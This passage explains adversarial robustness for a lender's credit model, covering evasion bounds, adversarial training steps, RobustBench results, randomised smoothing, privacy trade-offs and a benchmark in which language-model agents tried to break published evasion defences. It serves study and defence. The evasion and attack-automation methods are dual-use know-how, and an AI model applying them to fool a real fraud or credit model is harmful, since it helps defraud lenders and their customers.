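A linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose the lender rescales its 20 features to similar ranges, and a fraudster can change each of them by at most ε without raising suspicion. The best attack moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the score, which adds

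ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀|)

If ε is 0.1 and the weights have an average size of 0.05, the attack can add at most 0.1 to the score. With an average size of 0.02, it can add only 0.04. An applicant who scored 0.06 below the threshold could therefore cheat the first model but not the second, even with a full list of its weights, because knowing the weights helps a fraudster reach the maximum but doesn't raise it.

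The lender would have to train a model that separates good borrowers from bad ones with less total weight. That usually means ignoring features that are each only slightly useful, which makes the model more robust but less accurate. Dividing every weight by the same number wouldn't make the model more robust, because it would also bring applicants' scores closer to the threshold.

### Adversarial training

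Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against evasion, trains a model on attacked inputs. The developer chooses the largest change to defend against, ε, and looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to x, and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it.

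Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this procedure on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

1. Add a small random change to a training image.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each colour value.
3. Move every colour value by 2/255 of its range in the direction that increases the loss.
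4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce a loss that balances performance on the original and altered images.

People rarely notice a change of 8/255, which is about 3% of the range of pixel values. The ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. The best model in the study was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, and its training took more than 10²¹ calculations even though the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels.

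RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. For most models, that result comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but researchers have found stronger attacks for some. The table combines the leaderboard's best results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ImageNet figures from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which also gives the accuracy of the best ordinary models.

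| Benchmark | Largest change to each colour value | Best robust model, unaltered images | Same model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and zero on attacked ones, so adversarial training makes a large difference. But the robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. That model uses an add-on called MeanSparse, and when researchers more carefully attacked a CIFAR-10 model that uses the same add-on, its accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%.

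Most of AutoAttack's methods calculate gradients from the model's own parameters, so a gradient explanation gives an attacker nothing that these methods didn't already use. The accuracy figures for attacked images therefore estimate how accurate a model would remain if its operator released everything. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 20% of images only when somebody attacks them. Hiding gradients would still slow down an attacker who targets those images.

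Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled. Bunzel notes that its newest models date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers have published better results elsewhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported accuracies of 95.76% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74.97% on attacked ones, using a different type of network and much longer training. They measured the accuracy on attacked images themselves with AutoAttack, and such figures can fall later, as MeanSparse's did.

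An adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 44.04% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the best models now score about 30 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that developers can sustain this improvement by spending more on computing. Based on many training runs, they predict that accuracy will level off near 90% and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end GPUs.

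One estimate is that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right. Some attacks change a picture of a horse so much that people no longer see a horse, so the original label is a poor test of the model.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where there was a published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet. Every honest customer gets the less accurate model, whether or not anyone attacks the service.

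### Certified robustness

Unlike adversarial training, certified robustness gives a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, because it rests on a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the model's output.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to get such a proof. The service makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Unlike noise in an explanation, this noise affects the model's decisions.

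Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the answer can't change if the attacker's change to the input is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. When the two labels are equally likely, R is zero.

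The proof does not depend on how the attacker chooses the change, so it holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, its training data and every explanation the service has released. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed not to change.

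The guarantee also covers only changes up to length R, measured as the straight-line length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, well above an R of 0.64. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, an R of 0.64 covers only about 3/255 per value. The operator can increase σ to enlarge R, but noisier copies are harder to classify.

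Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes shorter than 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They used an existing image-generation model to remove noise from the noisy copies before classifying them.

The service needs a lot of computation because it has to estimate pA from samples. The table shows the R that an operator can claim with 99.9% confidence when σ is 0.5 in the best case, where every noisy copy gets the same label.

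| Noisy copies | Lowest plausible pA | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using 1,000 times as many copies increases R only about two and a half times. A service that needed 100,000 copies to certify each answer would have to run its model 100,000 times per query. An operator could reduce this computation by certifying a sample of inputs before launch and using fewer copies for daily traffic, but then it wouldn't know R for each customer's input.

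Other methods prove robustness without random noise. One such model on RobustBench, from 2020, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so a future attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 points. The model at the top of the leaderboard has no such guarantee. However, the certified model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too inaccurate for most services.

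RobustBench normally excludes defences with random steps because many of them only make gradients harder to use. It acknowledges in its rules that methods with proven robustness, such as randomised smoothing, are different.

### Which attacks a robust model would stop

A robust model resists evasion when the attacker's changes to the input stay within the size that its developer tested or certified. For images, this covers changes that people would barely notice. Loan applications are harder to protect because a fraudster isn't limited to small changes.

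Suppose the lender used randomised smoothing and one unit of income stood for $20,000. With an R of 0.64, overstating income by up to about $12,800 could not turn a refusal into an approval if nothing else changed. A real pay rise of the same size couldn't either. The lender wants its model to respond to real differences in income, so it can't make the model ignore false ones of the same size. It could tell them apart by checking payslips, but not by robust training.

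The same conflict affects counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual explanations and evasion attacks both depend on finding a nearby input that gets a different answer. If a model is guaranteed to give the same answer for every input within a distance R of the original, every counterfactual must be at least R away, so refused applicants would have to change more to get a loan.

Making a model more robust doesn't prevent extraction. One gradient from a robust linear model still reveals all its weights, because making the weights smaller doesn't hide them. A competitor could therefore copy the model as easily as before, and would still have a commercial reason to. A fraudster would have less reason to copy it, because fraudsters mainly want a copy for practising evasion, which is harder against a robust model.

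Inversion also remains possible because a robust model's SHAP values still depend on the applicant's data, though smaller weights may make some features harder to recover from rounded or noisy reports.

More robust models may make membership inference easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six methods of robust training and found that they could multiply an attacker's margin over guessing by up to 4.5. For example, if guessing is right 50% of the time, that increase would raise an attack's accuracy from 52% to 59%.

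Adversarial training makes a model fit the area around each training record as well as the record itself, which moves the decision boundary away from training records. Hamdache and colleagues' attack looks for records that lie unusually far from that boundary. If the boundary doesn't move as far from new records, their attack should work better on a robust model.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the privacy of training data to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict but an attacker can easily disturb. Robust training discourages a model from using these patterns, so by this account it would also reduce privacy.

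A lender that adopted adversarial training would have to repeat its membership tests and might need stricter limits on explanations. Adding differential privacy could protect the borrowers but would reduce accuracy again.

### A moving-target defence for electricity networks

Operators can also make a model harder to exploit by repeatedly changing parts of the system it monitors, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Sánchez Collado tested this approach, a form of moving-target defence, for intrusion detectors in electricity networks.

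A detector might learn that attacks in its training data all came from one network address. An explanation would show the address as the most important feature, and an attacker could then evade the detector by using a different address. If the operator regularly changes the addresses, the detector can't rely on them and has to learn other signs of an attack.

Spreading importance over more features helps when an attacker can change only a few of them. Suppose three features have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an attacker can change one feature by one unit. An attacker who sees an explanation can pick the first feature and move the score by 0.8. If all three weights were about 0.33, the same attacker could move the score by only about 0.33, and the explanation would not help them choose a feature.

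Sánchez Collado found that the defence redistributed feature importance and removed brittle correlations of this kind. The dissertation's abstract calls the gain in robustness significant and the extra load small, but gives no figures. The approach suits networks better than lending, because an operator can change its own network addresses but a lender can't change its applicants' incomes.

### Whether robustness can replace secrecy

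Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure when everything except the key is public. Machine learning might mature in the same way, so that operators can publish full explanations without helping attackers. For evasion, the rise from 44% to almost 74% on CIFAR-10 is some evidence of progress, but the predicted ceiling, the lack of newer leaderboard entries and the loss of ordinary accuracy all suggest that this goal is a long way off. Even with a perfectly robust model, the lender would have reasons to keep the model's weights and its borrowers' records secret.

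In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) expect most companies to do better by managing the risk around the model. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without robust training. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An error costs cₙ on a normal input and cₐ on an attacked one.

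- Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = pA, where z is the accuracy the robust model loses, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is accuracy. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points before it becomes the worse choice. The measured losses are several times larger.

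The calculation favours the robust model by assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on normal ones. With the measured accuracies instead, the best robust CIFAR-10 model would beat the best ordinary one only if attacks made up more than about 7% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold would be about 16%.

These thresholds depend heavily on what an attack costs. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake, which an honest borrower may repay or a court can order repaid, but a criminal may have moved the money abroad. If an error on an attacked input costs 100 times as much as a normal error, the thresholds fall to about 0.08% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for ImageNet. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a month might well see 20 serious fraud attempts, a rate of 0.2%.

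Robust models are also expensive to train. Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and operators have to pay for this again each time they retrain. Raff and colleagues also cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Their title is more absolute than their argument. They sort attacks by how realistic they are and whether other measures can deal with them, and they accept that some operators need robust models. For instance, they recommend cryptographic signatures against poisoning, since a signature shows whether someone has altered the training data. But they consider public-facing fraud models more likely targets than models a company uses only internally.

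Explanations affect this calculation by changing how often attacks succeed. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, attacks limited to 1,000 queries rarely succeeded without explanations but usually succeeded with gradients. If the lender can keep successful attacks rare by restricting access to explanations, a more robust model would prevent few additional attacks. But if attackers can get explanations anyway, robustness becomes much more valuable.

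Access controls may stop nearly every attack, but they stop almost none once somebody leaks the parameters. A leak does little to weaken a robust model's defenses, because its developers tested it against attackers who already had the parameters. Robustness therefore matters most for models that operators publish or install on customers' devices, where they can't control access.

### Automated attack research

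Breaking a new defence has usually required a specialist. If AI systems can do this work, more attackers will be able to design adaptive attacks, but so will the lender's testers.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could break defences against evasion without human help. They gave an AI agent a description of each defence and its code, and asked it to produce altered images that fooled the defended classifier. The benchmark had 51 defence implementations from research projects and 24 simplified versions from a training course.

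An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the simplified implementations of defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on real code succeeded on 21% of it and on 54% of the simplified versions. Untidy code probably explains much of the difference, because the simplified versions also implemented genuine defences from the literature. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defence didn't help much.

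These figures date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks. The figures are a starting point for comparison, but they are weak evidence of what a present-day agent could do.

For the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that described defences and provided code, but they could get the code from only 46 to run. Often they couldn't recreate the old software it needed. An agent that could repair such code would help the lender try out published defences as well as attack them.

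If attack research became easier, it would weaken defences that have held up only because few people have tested them. A certified guarantee would still hold, since the proof already covers every attack below R. Quotas would still limit how often an automated attacker could query the service, but new attacks might need far fewer queries than the lender assumed when setting the quotas, so the lender would have to repeat its tests more often.
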